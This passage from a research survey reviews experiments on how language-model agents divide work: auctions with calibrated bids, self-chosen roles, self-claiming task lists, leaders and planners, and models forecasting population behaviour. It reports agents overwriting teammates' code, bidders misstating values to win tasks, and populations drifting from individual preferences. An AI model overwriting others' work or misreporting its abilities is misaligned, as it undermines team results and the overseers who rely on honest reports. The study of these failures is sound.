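- **If B bids 12 for task 1,** it wins a task that is worth nothing to it. A gets 9 instead of 10, so B pays 1 and ends up with a loss of 1.

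For honesty to be the best strategy, each agent must know its own values, and those values must not depend on what the others know. Agents must also care about their own value minus payments, and they must not collude. The auctioneer must find the assignment with the highest total bid value. If it charges the same kind of payment but awards tasks greedily, an agent can sometimes gain by lying. In the original example, greedy awarding gives an honest B task 2, for a gain of 1. If B instead bids 12 for task 1, which is worth 9 to it, B wins that task, pays 1 and gains 8.

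Payment rules do not help an agent that misjudges its own ability. If B believes that task 1 is worth 12 to it, it bids 12 and expects to gain 11 after paying 1. The rule rewards agents for reporting what they believe. B has done so, and the team still gets 9. Repeated losses might teach B to bid lower, but only if B remembers them and somebody measures the real value of its work.

Some evidence suggests that payment rules are not the main problem for language models. Fradkin and Krishnan report that in their later auctions, changing how the prompt presented the auction had a larger effect on bidding than changing the payment rule had on the accuracy of the allocation.

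### Bidding among language-model agents

Auctions could help teams of language models if each agent knows something about a task that a central planner does not. Fradkin and Krishnan show this with a model of two agents, one cheap and one expensive, that know in advance whether they can do a task. The auction gives each task to the cheapest agent that can do it, and neither agent attempts a task that both would fail.

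Suppose a finished task is worth 10. The cheap agent costs 1 and can do half of the tasks, while the expensive one costs 3 and can do 80%, with the two abilities independent. The auction gives each task to the cheapest agent that can do it, for an average net value of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 7 = 7.3 per task. Always using the expensive agent yields 5, as does running both at once, and always using the cheap agent yields 4. The auction does better only because the agents know which tasks they can do.

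Real models have much less of this knowledge. An agent is well calibrated if it completes about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports tests of Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although the Claude models seemed to be getting less overconfident. Most models still did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't, so their bids contained some useful information despite being too high.

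Small differences in stated confidence can have large effects on a bid. In Fradkin and Krishnan's simulation, each model faced a randomly chosen price limit instead of rival bidders and won if its bid was below the limit. The bid was the payment at which the model would expect to break even, where p is its stated chance of success:

bid = (token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

The penalty for failure was $2, and the limits ranged from $0 to $1. If the tokens cost $0.10, a model that estimates its chance of success at 93% bids $0.26 and usually wins, while one that estimates it at 63% bids $1.33, which is above every limit, and never wins. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was close to the first figure and GPT-5.2's was close to the second, though the two models solved the same share of the tasks. GPT-5.2 earned about $0.006 per task, compared with $0.385 if it had had perfect self-knowledge.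 Gemini earned $0.303 out of a possible $0.391, so underconfidence cost more than overconfidence in this setting.

With competing bidders, overconfidence does more damage. *Agora* tests an auction in which models bid for individual steps of a problem. In one version the models bid with their raw confidence. In the other, the system first corrects each model's confidence using its record on earlier questions. The scores, in percent, were as follows:

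| Test | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

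On four of the five tests, the auction with raw confidence did worse than one model working alone. With corrected confidence, it did better on all five, but the gains varied widely. The largest was on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding information and the other at reasoning about it. The gain on SciCode was only 0.2 points, probably because the correction relied on competitive programming problems rather than scientific code. AIME has 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by more than three points.

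It is also unclear whether bidding is better than having one model assign the work. Fradkin and Krishnan ran a market in which six models bid on 50 programming tasks. The market solved 29 tasks, and GPT-5.2 working alone with the same tools solved 24. When they replaced the bidding with a central model that assigned each task, the team solved 27. A second run of the market solved only 23, six fewer than the first run, which is a larger difference than the market's original lead over GPT-5.2. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the gain over a single model mainly to the mix of models, not to the bidding. When they gave each model a summary of its own record before it bid, the market solved 28.

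Even a model with good estimates may submit the wrong bid. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) reports tests in which six small reasoning models chose bids from a menu in scenarios based on eBay prices. The models sometimes passed over the best option even though their own written calculations ranked it first, and their errors tended towards the highest bid on the menu. With the largest reasoning budget, wrong choices lost 7% to 17% of the surplus that a simple calculator would have earned. The scenarios involved purchases rather than task auctions, but a system designer could avoid the same error by having ordinary code calculate the bid from the model's estimates.

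Better calibration may not be enough, because a single number leaves out a lot. *COALESCE* (2025) points out that language-model agents' skills are often qualitative and their results uncertain, which makes proposals hard to compare. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), each agent bids with a plan for doing the task instead of a number. A jury of the agent and its peers helps estimate the plan's value, and the agent with the lowest cost minus value wins. Removing the agent's own vote made the results worse, so self-assessment was useful when combined with the peers' judgments.

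Other systems rely on reputation. In the simulated job market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), clients weigh an agent's price against its reputation, and an agent can give up income now to train for later jobs. *Diagon* (2026) describes a market where each sealed bid contains a price and a written proposal. After reviewing the work, the buyer pays between 50% and 100% of the winning bid, and the market adds the outcome to both sides' histories. A buyer can therefore penalize poor work, but it can also underpay for good work, which somewhat damages its own reputation.

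It is also possible to leave out stated confidence altogether. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, had agents pass tasks to neighbours according to their workloads and verified success rates. An agent i scores each neighbour j as follows:

score = (backlog of i − backlog of j) + V × (success rate of j − success rate of i)

V sets how much success matters compared with waiting time. If agent i has six tasks and a 50% success rate, agent j has four tasks and a 90% success rate, and V is 10, the score is (6 − 4) + 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 6. Agent i passes the task on if the highest score exceeds a set margin. The system doesn't need a language model to estimate anything. It had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared and processed tasks 4.7 to 22.7 times as fast as the others.

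The method uses an agent's success rate on a type of task, such as coding, so it cannot predict which specific task, such as writing a particular parser, a usually reliable agent will get wrong. The method also requires a reliable way to check past answers. When several agents work on parts of a task, each gets the same credit or blame for the final answer, even if only one of them made the mistake.

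### What an auction records

Suppose the coding team logs its auctions. The log shows that A bid 12 for the parser, B bid 13, and B won and accepted the work. If the parser later crashes, an investigator can establish who had the task, who else was available and whether the system followed its own rule. When agents pick tasks from a list instead, there may be no record of the alternatives.

The protocol has to be designed to keep a record of how tasks were allocated. In Smith's contract net, each message carries a contract number and names its sender, but there is no central register of contracts, so an investigator would have to collect the messages from the nodes involved. The winner of an ordinary auction sends no acceptance because its bid was already binding. Only a node that receives a contract without bidding must accept or refuse it, and it must give a reason for refusing.

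MURDOCH's robots communicate anonymously, addressing messages to whichever robots have the necessary equipment. This makes the team robust when robots come and go, but it makes the messages less useful as evidence. Kashid and Kumat, by contrast, included the names of the auctioneer and the bidder in every bid. An investigator can still use MURDOCH's repeated renewals and acknowledgements to check whether the winner was still responding during the work.

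An investigator cannot tell from a log of bids why a bid was wrong. B's bid of 13 might have come from overconfidence, outdated information, an arithmetic error or a deliberate attempt to win. Storing the parts of each bid would help. If B expected quality 18 at cost 5, the investigator could compare both figures with the results and see which was wrong, but not why B expected them.

The log also shows little about how the winner did the work. Gerkey and Matarić deliberately let robots carry out a task "in any way they wish". The coding team's log can prove that B accepted the parser task, but only a trace of the work itself can show whether B tried the parser on an empty file.

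## What happens when language-model agents choose their own tasks?

Agents can also divide work without bidding if each one looks at what needs doing and picks a task. No agent has to state a utility, so the wrong agent can't win a task by bidding overconfidently. But each agent has to find out what the others are doing.

Two experiments from March 2026 seem to disagree about whether letting agents choose their own tasks works. Dochkina found that agents choosing their own roles did better than agents under a coordinator. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams whose agents claimed their own tasks were typically slower than a single agent.

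### Choosing roles in a fixed order

Dochkina gave more than 20,000 written assignments to teams of 4 to 256 agents, using eight language models. The assignments had four levels of difficulty. Level 1 involves a single field, such as checking the security of an interface between programs. Level 3 involves at least three fields and 10 to 20 steps, some of which depend on earlier ones, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. Level 4 adds missing information and conflicting interests, such as a dispute over resources between a chief executive, the lawyers and the finance director.

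Dochkina tested eight coordination protocols and reports detailed results for four:

- **Coordinator.** One agent reads the assignment and gives every other agent a role and a phase of the work. The others then work in parallel.
- **Sequential.** The agents act one at a time in a fixed order. Each reads everything that earlier agents have finished, then picks a role or abstains.
- **Broadcast.** All the agents announce their intended roles at the same time. They read the announcements and then make their final choices, again all at once.
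- **Shared.** The agents can look up which roles agents took on earlier assignments, but they all choose at the same moment, without seeing one another's current choices.

In the coding job, under Sequential, A might write the parser, B might read it and write tests, and C might document what it finds. Under Shared, all three might decide that the parser comes first and each write their own.

A separate language model graded each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use. The quality score is the sum of the four grades divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1. A pilot used eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini on Level 3 and 4 assignments. The final test used 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Level 3.

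| Protocol | How agents get their roles | Pilot | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each chooses in turn | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Broadcast | All announce, then choose | 0.510 | Not reported |
| Shared | All choose at once | 0.503 | Not reported |

In the final test, Sequential earned about 14.0 of the 16 possible points and Coordinator about 12.3. Sequential also won with two open-weight models, by 0.829 to 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2 and by 0.800 to 0.713 with GLM-5. But the protocol that gave agents the most freedom came last in the pilot, well behind the coordinator. Although the title of Dochkina's paper recommends dropping the hierarchy, the teams that beat the coordinator still worked in an order set by someone else.

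Dochkina explains the ranking by the information each agent has when it chooses. In Sequential, the agent sees finished work, whereas announced intentions can change, records of old assignments may not fit the new one, and a coordinator's plan is only as good as one agent's judgement.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once. Sequential agents chose their own roles and also saw finished work, while the coordinator's agents did neither. Dochkina doesn't report a test in which a coordinator assigned the roles and the agents then worked in turn, which would separate the two effects.

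A later experiment suggests that seeing another agent's finished work helps a great deal by itself. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents one request each for the same program, so neither agent chose its task. Some pairs of requests called for incompatible changes to the same code, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. When two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on these pairs in parallel, unaware of each other, the combined code met both requests 16% of the time. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, the result met both requests 54% of the time, and the agents used almost the same number of tokens. A single agent given both requests met them 62% of the time.

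An agent that can see another agent's work may still overwrite it. On the conflicting pairs, the second agent did so in 23% of hand-offs. Showing agents the history of who had changed what raised the overwrite rate across all pairs from 15% to 30%. Agents often compared the earlier edits with their own request, took them for failed attempts to fulfill it, and replaced them.

Working in turn is also slow. With 16 agents, a coordinator needs two stages, one to plan and one for all the agents to work at once, while Sequential needs 16. Dochkina acknowledges that this delay may be prohibitive for very large teams. One proposed remedy is to let agents work in batches, with each batch seeing the output of the previous ones.

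The grading is another reason for caution, because nobody carried out the agents' plans and no human graded them. A contradiction between two sections of a migration plan lowers the score only if the model judge notices it, whereas a parser that contradicts its documentation will eventually fail for some user. Dochkina also warns that model judges may prefer wordy answers. That preference would favour Sequential if agents that build on one another's text produce longer solutions. All the assignments were synthetic, so it's unclear how large the advantage would be in a real company.

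### Role names, abstention and weaker models

Teams of eight agents used 5,006 different role names across all assignments. Dochkina concludes that agents reinvent their specializations for each assignment.

The figure counts names, however, and two names can describe the same work. "API security reviewer" and "reviewer of API security" would count as two roles. In teams of 64, 54% of the names occurred only once, which could result from varied wording as easily as from varied work. Those teams used 5,010 names, only four more than the teams of eight, and Dochkina does not explain why the numbers are so close. The count is therefore evidence that an agent's next job title is hard to predict, but much weaker evidence that its next task is hard to predict.

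Other evidence suggests that agents without assigned roles may not specialize. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) describes teams that solved mathematics problems with assigned roles such as planner and executor. With roles, every agent gave its own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds. When the researchers deleted the role instructions, this rose to at least 84.6%, so most teams were no longer dividing the work. The new prompt also asked every agent for its current best answer, which may explain part of the increase. Assigned roles did not make the first answer more accurate, so a team can stop dividing the work without getting worse results, at least on problems that one agent can solve alone.

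Sequential also lets agents abstain. C might see that the parser, tests and documentation are all finished and decide it has nothing to add. In an experiment that Dochkina calls representative, 60 agents did not contribute, 38 of them voluntarily. (A figure caption gives the voluntary share as 38%, which does not match.) Under Coordinator, 60 agents also did no work, but the coordinator had excluded all of them. In teams of 256, about 45% of agents were idle. This did no visible harm to quality, which was 0.967, compared with 0.964 for teams of 64. But these were Level 1 assignments, on which scores were already close to the maximum.

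Abstention saves money if agents judge their own usefulness correctly, but may leave part of the job undone if they don't. Dochkina reports that weaker models abstained too often and left gaps, but also that GLM-5, the paper's example of a weaker model, abstained only 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Claude. These findings are hard to reconcile unless other weak models abstained much more often than GLM-5.

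GLM-5 is also the main evidence that letting agents choose their own roles can lower scores. GLM-5 and Claude both scored 0.574 with fixed roles. When eight agents chose roles freely, Claude scored 0.594 and GLM-5 scored 0.519. Dochkina infers that models need a certain level of ability before self-organization helps them. On the 16-point scale, Claude gained about a third of a point and GLM-5 lost about nine-tenths, but Dochkina reports no significance test for either change.

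GLM-5 did better in Sequential, where it chose its roles, than under a coordinator, so the reversal, even if real, does not show that weaker models always need assigned roles. The problem seems to have been unstructured choice, and a fixed order with finished work to read may have been enough to solve it.

### Claiming tasks from a shared list

Mieczkowski and colleagues measured speed and errors instead of relying on judgments of quality. Each job consisted of twenty Python functions that together formed a mathematics library, a sales analysis or a program for drawing graphics. Each function had its own file, an exact description and tests written in advance. Teams had one to five agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

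The researchers varied how many of the functions depended on one another, because dependence limits how much a team can gain. Amdahl's law, which Amdahl formulated for computers with several processors, expresses this limit. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and the rest cannot, then s agents can speed up the job by at most

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes one agent 60 minutes, and half of the work can run in parallel. Five agents would need 30 minutes for the serial half and 6 minutes for the parallel half, so they would finish in 36 minutes, 1.67 times as fast as one agent. Even an unlimited number of agents could only halve the time.

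| Type of job | Functions in a dependent chain | Independent functions | Amdahl's limit for five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.2 |

Amdahl's law assumes that the other agents wait during the serial part. In these jobs they don't have to, because one agent can work through the chain while the rest write independent functions. If all twenty functions took equally long, two agents could finish the mixed job twice as fast as one, although the law gives a maximum speedup of only 1.33. The limits in the table are therefore lower than a perfectly coordinated team could achieve.

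In the first experiment, a program divided the functions among the agents before work began and gave each chain of dependent functions to a single agent. In the second, the agents claimed functions for themselves. They worked in rounds, and at the start of each round every agent saw a list with the status and owner of every task. The agents then replied at the same time, and each could claim a task, edit a file, run the tests or mark a task complete.

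Teams with preassigned tasks had a median speedup of 1.36, so a job that takes one agent an hour would take them about 44 minutes. Teams whose agents claimed their own tasks had a median of 0.88, so the same job would take them about 68 minutes. The difference was largest on the highly parallel jobs, where a team has the most to gain. The medians may overstate the speed of self-claiming teams, because the researchers repeated runs that exceeded the time limit, and all 91 repeats were for self-claiming teams.

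Mieczkowski and colleagues found three kinds of conflict in the self-claiming teams:

- **Concurrent writes.** Two or more agents edited the same file at once, and one version silently replaced another.
- **Rewrites.** An agent replaced a file that a teammate had written in an earlier round.
- **Work out of order.** An agent tried to write a function before a function that it relied on existed.

In one run, three agents all claimed the first task in the first round. The task was to write a function that rounds numbers for a drawing. One agent planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. All three had seen the same list, which showed the task as unclaimed, and copies of one model are likely to make the same choice from the same list. The software locked each file while an agent was writing to it, but a second agent could presumably still replace the file a moment later.

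These conflicts help explain why self-claiming teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for preassigned teams. The failures occurred during the work, when agents could still fix them. A run counted as successful once the agents had marked all twenty tasks complete, whether or not the final code passed its tests. The figures therefore don't show that self-claiming teams delivered worse software.

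Letting agents choose their own tasks reduced the time that teams spent waiting for slow agents. When tasks were preassigned, the slowest agent in a round typically finished 2.64 seconds after the average one. When agents could take over unclaimed work, the delay fell to 1.42 seconds. However, the teams lost more time to conflicts and messages than they saved.

Many of the agents' messages were useless. In one run with Gemini, 45% of replies contributed nothing, and some were only congratulations to a teammate for finishing a task. In a run with Claude, an agent called Dev3 said in 13 consecutive rounds that it was waiting for task 5. Its message listed Dev3 as the task's owner, so the agent may have been waiting for itself. Larger teams whose agents chose their own tasks used more tokens but were no faster.

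Stricter locks prevent duplicate claims but can cause delays. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, let agents of equal status claim tasks through a shared file with locks. Agents held the locks for too long or did not release them at all, and Cursor later wrote that the approach "failed quickly". A lock that expires unless the agent renews it, like a MURDOCH contract, would at least free tasks in the second case.

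Carlini's 16 agents at Anthropic also used locks, with more success. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code and merged in the others' changes before submitting its own, so half-finished work stayed out of the shared version. But this arrangement broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel and all hit the same bug in their compiler.

A manager can make conflicts between agents rarer but cannot prevent them all. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system in which a manager gives each coding agent a separate set of files. Conflicts still occur because agents need to read or edit files outside their own set, such as a utility that several parts of the program use.

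### Leaders, planners and orchestrators

Teams without an appointed leader sometimes end up with one. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the data for a problem among 2 to 100 agents, so that none can solve it alone. The agents do not choose tasks, but they decide whom to contact, what to share and who will combine the results. The problems have three levels. At Level I, such as finding the largest number, each agent only has to pass on one result. At Level II, agents mostly need data from their neighbours. At Level III, such as sorting all the numbers, any agent may need data from any other.

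On a Level I problem with 20 agents, the agents sent nearly all their messages to Agent 0, which collected the results. Every agent had the same instructions apart from its number and its data, so Agent 0 probably became the leader because zero is the obvious number to pick. Some of the prompts suggested finding a leader, so this was not entirely spontaneous.

Liu and colleagues counted an agent as a leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. They then compared success rates:

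| Level | Success without a leader | Success with a leader | Share of runs that had a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 62.1% | 56.8% | 27.5% |
| II | 59.0% | 23.5% | 21.8% |
| III | 33.3% | 0% | 23.8% |

The researchers believe that leaders hurt performance on the hardest problems because one agent cannot process all the data it receives. The numbers fit this explanation but do not prove it. Agents may turn to one teammate because the work is already going badly, and team size could affect both leadership and success. The definition of a leader is also loose, since an agent that receives many questions counts as one even if it decides nothing. The table probably covers only some of the runs, because its last row implies an overall success rate of about 25% at Level III, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 11.7% at that level.

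Leaders could also be useful. In one successful run, five agents calculating an average sent their partial results to Agent 0, which returned the answer. All five checked and submitted it within four rounds.

An appointed leader can control a team more or less closely, as Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, showed with a simulated kitchen. Agents had to collect ingredients, cook them and deliver dishes before the orders expired. An "orchestrator" chose every action for every agent. A "planner" wrote a general plan whenever an order arrived, ended or expired, and the agents chose their own actions within it. In the third arrangement, each agent acted independently. With six agents, the results included:

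| Arrangement | Models | Orders completed | Cost | Orders per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | Llama 70B | 40 | $26.0 | 1.5 |
| Planner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet plans, Llama 70B acts | 77 | $15.9 | 4.8 |
| Orchestrator | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98 | $27.1 | 3.6 |

The orchestrator completed the most orders, and the planner completed the most per dollar. Agents also spent less time idle under a planner than under an orchestrator. However, the independent agents worked without Claude, so the table compares different models as well as different arrangements. With GPT-4o instead of Claude, the orchestrator completed 40 orders and the planner 42, hardly more than the independent Llama agents.

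The planner also had trouble telling from performance which workers were better when they ran different models. It allocated work more efficiently once the researchers gave it each model's success rate, so a central planner needs reliable information about agents' abilities, just as an auctioneer does.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Dochkina means something different by "centralized" than Mieczkowski and colleagues do. Dochkina's coordinator was a language model that had to devise a division of labour before work started. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, people had already split each job into twenty well-defined functions, a program that knew all the dependencies assigned those functions, and no agent led the team. Self-organizing agents could plausibly do better than agents following a language model's plan and still do worse than agents following a careful plan made by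 people.

The two experiments also gave agents different choices. In Dochkina's experiment, agents decided what kind of contribution to make, so choosing a role included deciding how to split the assignment. Mieczkowski and colleagues told their agents not to split the functions any further, so letting them claim their own tasks added the risk of conflict without giving them a chance to find a better division of the work.

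What the agents could see before choosing explains more of the difference. The self-claiming teams resemble Dochkina's Shared protocol more than the Sequential one, because their agents all chose at the same time. The self-claiming teams and the Shared teams both did badly. The shared task list showed who owned each task at the start of a round, but not what teammates were about to claim.

Announcing intentions seems to help only a little. In Dochkina's pilot, Broadcast scored 0.510, barely above Shared. When Mediratta and colleagues gave parallel agents a shared file for messages, success on conflicting requests rose from 16% to 20–22%, far below the 54% for agents that worked in turn. Some agents agreed on a sound design but then departed from it, while others left the job of combining their code to each other. These agents ran a newer model than those in Dochkina's pilot or in Mieczkowski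 and colleagues' work, so the problem had persisted in better models.

Simultaneous choice can work if agents settle conflicts before they do the work. In simulations by Sinishaw and colleagues, robots often chose the same goal. Robots using one model, Qwen2.5-VL, had 1,497 conflicts in 500 trials. But every robot had the distances from all robots to all goals, and they could agree which one would take a contested goal before travelling further. Teams using Gemma 4 12B, the model that agreed most often, needed 13.78 steps on average, close to the 13.17 of the best possible assignment. Always giving a contested goal to the lowest-numbered robot took 14.06 steps, so even a crude rule worked fairly well. In the coding teams, by contrast, two agents could each write a whole function before either learned of the other's claim.

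The choice of measure also matters. Dochkina mainly compares teams on quality, while Mieczkowski and colleagues mainly compare them on speed. A team whose agents work strictly in turn can do well on quality, but it gains no speed from having several agents because only one works at a time.

Finally, the studies differ in how far one agent's work depends on another's. A robot can reach its goal whatever the others do, unless they block its path. The tests by Liu and colleagues are at the other extreme. DeepSeek-V3.1's average success in them fell from 62.0% at Level I to 35.1% at Level II and 11.7% at Level III. Some of this drop reflects harder problems, but much of it comes from the need to coordinate. On Level III problems sized for ten agents, a single agent using another model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 60% when it had all the data, while teams of ten such agents solved 9%.

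Self-claiming slowed Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams most on jobs made up almost entirely of independent functions, where the agents' main problem was choosing the same task. So dependence between tasks does not explain all the problems with self-claiming. When tasks do depend on one another, agents can fail even if each has a different task and does it well. Mediratta and colleagues let parallel agents run the tests for their own requests and correct their code. The resulting code worked together for only 38% of the conflicting pairs, while a single agent with both requests and all the tests succeeded 98% of the time.

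## How far can the behaviour of a self-organising team be predicted?

Someone who runs a self-organising team may want to forecast its average results, the choices of one agent, or the chance of a rare and harmful event. There is good evidence that some averages can be predicted, but the evidence on predicting an individual agent's choices is patchy, and there is very little on predicting rare events.

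In arguing for robots that negotiate openly, Gerkey and Matarić wrote that the exact behaviour of emergent systems is difficult or impossible to predict. They knew of equations that accurately described real robots pulling sticks and gathering objects, but objected that these did not guide the design of a team and were insufficient for complex tasks or precise control.

Two years later, Matarić co-wrote a partial answer, *Analysis of Dynamic Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Lerman, Jones and colleagues, 2006), which derived equations for the share of robots that will work on each of two tasks when the robots cannot communicate with one another. The equations predict averages over many runs, so they are compatible with the earlier paper's claim that nobody can predict exact behaviour.

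### A model of robots choosing between two tasks

The robots collect red and green pucks. Each works on one colour at a time, is never idle and sees only the part of the arena in front of it. It remembers the colours of the last pucks it saw and reconsiders its task at regular intervals. A robot that is collecting green pucks switches to red with this probability:

P(switch to red) = red pucks remembered / all pucks remembered

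A robot that remembers three red pucks and seven green ones has a 30% chance of switching to red. The rule for switching to green is the same with the colours reversed.

Let p be the probability that a robot is working on red, μ the true share of red pucks, and ε the rate at which robots reconsider. If robots have seen enough pucks, then on average the share of red in their memories is μ. Robots join the red task at the rate ε(1 − p)μ and leave it at the rate εp(1 − μ), so

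dp/dt = ε(1 − p)μ − εp(1 − μ) = ε(μ − p)

The solution, for a starting share p₀, is

p(t) = μ + (p₀ − μ)e^(−εt)

The share of robots on red approaches the share of red pucks, quickly at first and then more slowly. The robots in the test reconsidered about every 10 seconds, so ε was 0.1 per second. If 20 robots all start on red when 30% of the pucks are red, the equation predicts an average of about 11 robots on red after 10 seconds and about 7 after 30 seconds, approaching 6 over time.

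The model also gives a margin of error. Because the robots choose independently and with the same probability, the number on red follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses:

P(n robots on red) = [N! / (n!(N − n)!)] · pⁿ(1 − p)^(N−n)

With 20 robots and equal numbers of red and green pucks, the average number of robots on red is 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. There is a 74% chance that between 8 and 12 robots are on red, but only an 18% chance that exactly 10 are. A forecast of which colour a particular robot is on would be right only half the time.

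Lerman and colleagues tested the model in a physically realistic simulation with 20 robots and 50 pucks. The share of red pucks started at 30%, jumped to 80% after 500 seconds and fell to 50% after 1,000. Averaged over ten runs, the share of robots working on red pucks closely followed the predicted curve, even though the researchers had adjusted no parameters to fit it. The model also predicted that robots with longer memories would adapt more slowly. A robot that remembers 100 pucks and sees about two every 10 seconds needs more than eight minutes to clear the old mix from its memory.

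The test of the margin of error was weaker. The observed spread matched the binomial curve, but the researchers had centred the curve on the measured averages instead of the predicted ones. When 80% of the pucks were red, an average of 14 of the 20 robots (70%) were on red, instead of the predicted 16.

Prediction also became harder when robots reacted to one another. In a second version, each robot displayed the colour it was collecting, and the others took this into account. The share of robots collecting red swung back and forth before settling at the right level. To reproduce the swings, the researchers had to make the memory in the equations about a fifth or a sixth as long as in the simulation. They thought this was because robots saw several objects at once and often saw the same area twice.

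### Response thresholds

The robots in that model are all alike. Biologists who study ants and other social insects often use a model in which individuals differ. Each individual has a threshold θ for a task, and the task has a level of demand s, such as the amount of waste in the nest. The chance that an individual takes the task is

P = s² / (s² + θ²)

If the demand s is 2, an individual with threshold θ = 1 takes the task with probability 4/5 = 0.8, and one with θ = 4 takes it with probability 4/20 = 0.2. The individual with the low threshold becomes a specialist even though nobody gave it the job. If the specialists disappear, the work piles up and demand rises. Once s reaches 8, an individual with θ = 4 also takes the task with probability 0.8.

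Suppose a group has five members with θ = 1, who each take the task with probability 0.8, and five with θ = 4, who each take it with probability 0.2, while demand stays at 2. On average, 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5 members take the task, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, or 25% of the average. In a group of 1,000 with the same mix, the average is 500 and the standard deviation is about 13, or 2.5% of the average. Individual choices are no easier to predict in the larger group. Someone who knows a member's threshold can guess its choice correctly 80% of the time in either group.

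A developer could estimate something like a threshold for a language-model agent by recording how often it takes a task as the backlog grows. But copies of one model would probably have similar thresholds, so they would lack the differences that produce specialists in the insect model. Those differences would have to come from the agents' instructions or from what each agent has already done.

### Copies of one model do not choose independently

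Both models rely on individuals choosing independently, so that their unusual choices tend to cancel out. Copies of a language model may instead all make the same unusual choice.

Suppose 16 agents each have a 50% chance of working on the documentation. If they choose independently, the number who do so is usually within 2 of the average, which is 8. If they all react in the same way to some accidental feature of the task list, the number is either 0 or 16. The average over many runs is still 8, but a forecast of 8 is never right. Between these extremes, if ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, then

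variance = N · p(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Suppose a team has 16 agents (N = 16), each with a 50% chance of working on documentation (p = 0.5), and the correlation between any two agents' choices is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5). The standard deviation of the number working on documentation is then 5.8, compared with 2 if the agents chose independently. With the same p and ρ, the standard deviation of the share working on documentation stays above 35 percentage points however many agents join.

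This kind of correlation seems to appear both in Carlini's agents, which all ran into the same compiler bug, and in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, where three agents claimed the same first task. But correlation can also make forecasting easier, because someone who knows what the copies tend to do can learn a lot about all of them from one measurement.

### Forecasting what a population will settle on

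In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used such measurements to predict the behaviour of whole populations. Their agents played a naming game rather than dividing work. In the game, two randomly selected agents each choose one of two words, and each gains 100 points if the words match or loses 50 if they don't. The agents remember their last five encounters and never see the whole population, yet nearly every population ends up using a single word.

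An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five encounters has only 1,365 possible memory states. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word in each state, for four models and eleven pairs of words. They then simulated populations by drawing choices from these probabilities. The simulations closely matched populations of the actual language models.

For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation:

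dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term represents agents leaving state k, and the second represents agents arriving. As in Lerman and colleagues' model, the equation describes shares of the population rather than individual agents.

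The outcome became more certain as populations grew. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African". Populations of three agents settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs, populations of ten in 72.0%, populations of 100 in 98.1%, and populations of 1,000 in practically all. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

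A group's choice could also differ from its members' initial preference. Flint and colleagues call this "collective misalignment", by which they do not mean a conflict with human values. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". All four models had nearly the same initial tendencies for "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his". For two other word pairs, large Llama populations never settled on either word. The equation accounts for this too, because in those cases neither consensus is stable enough to attract the population.

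These results don't transfer directly to teams that divide work. Most such teams are small, and the game's outcome was often uncertain in small groups. Agents in the game also succeed by making the same choice, whereas agents dividing a job usually need to make different ones.

### Does aligning each agent make a population predictable?

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) defines unruly swarms as populations whose interactions produce behaviour that "cannot be predicted by aligning agents individually". Bariach and Law give two reasons why aligning each agent is not enough. Agents that are individually aligned may not be aligned as a group, and no real environment will contain only aligned agents. They illustrate the problem with a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer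 captains may turn back next time.

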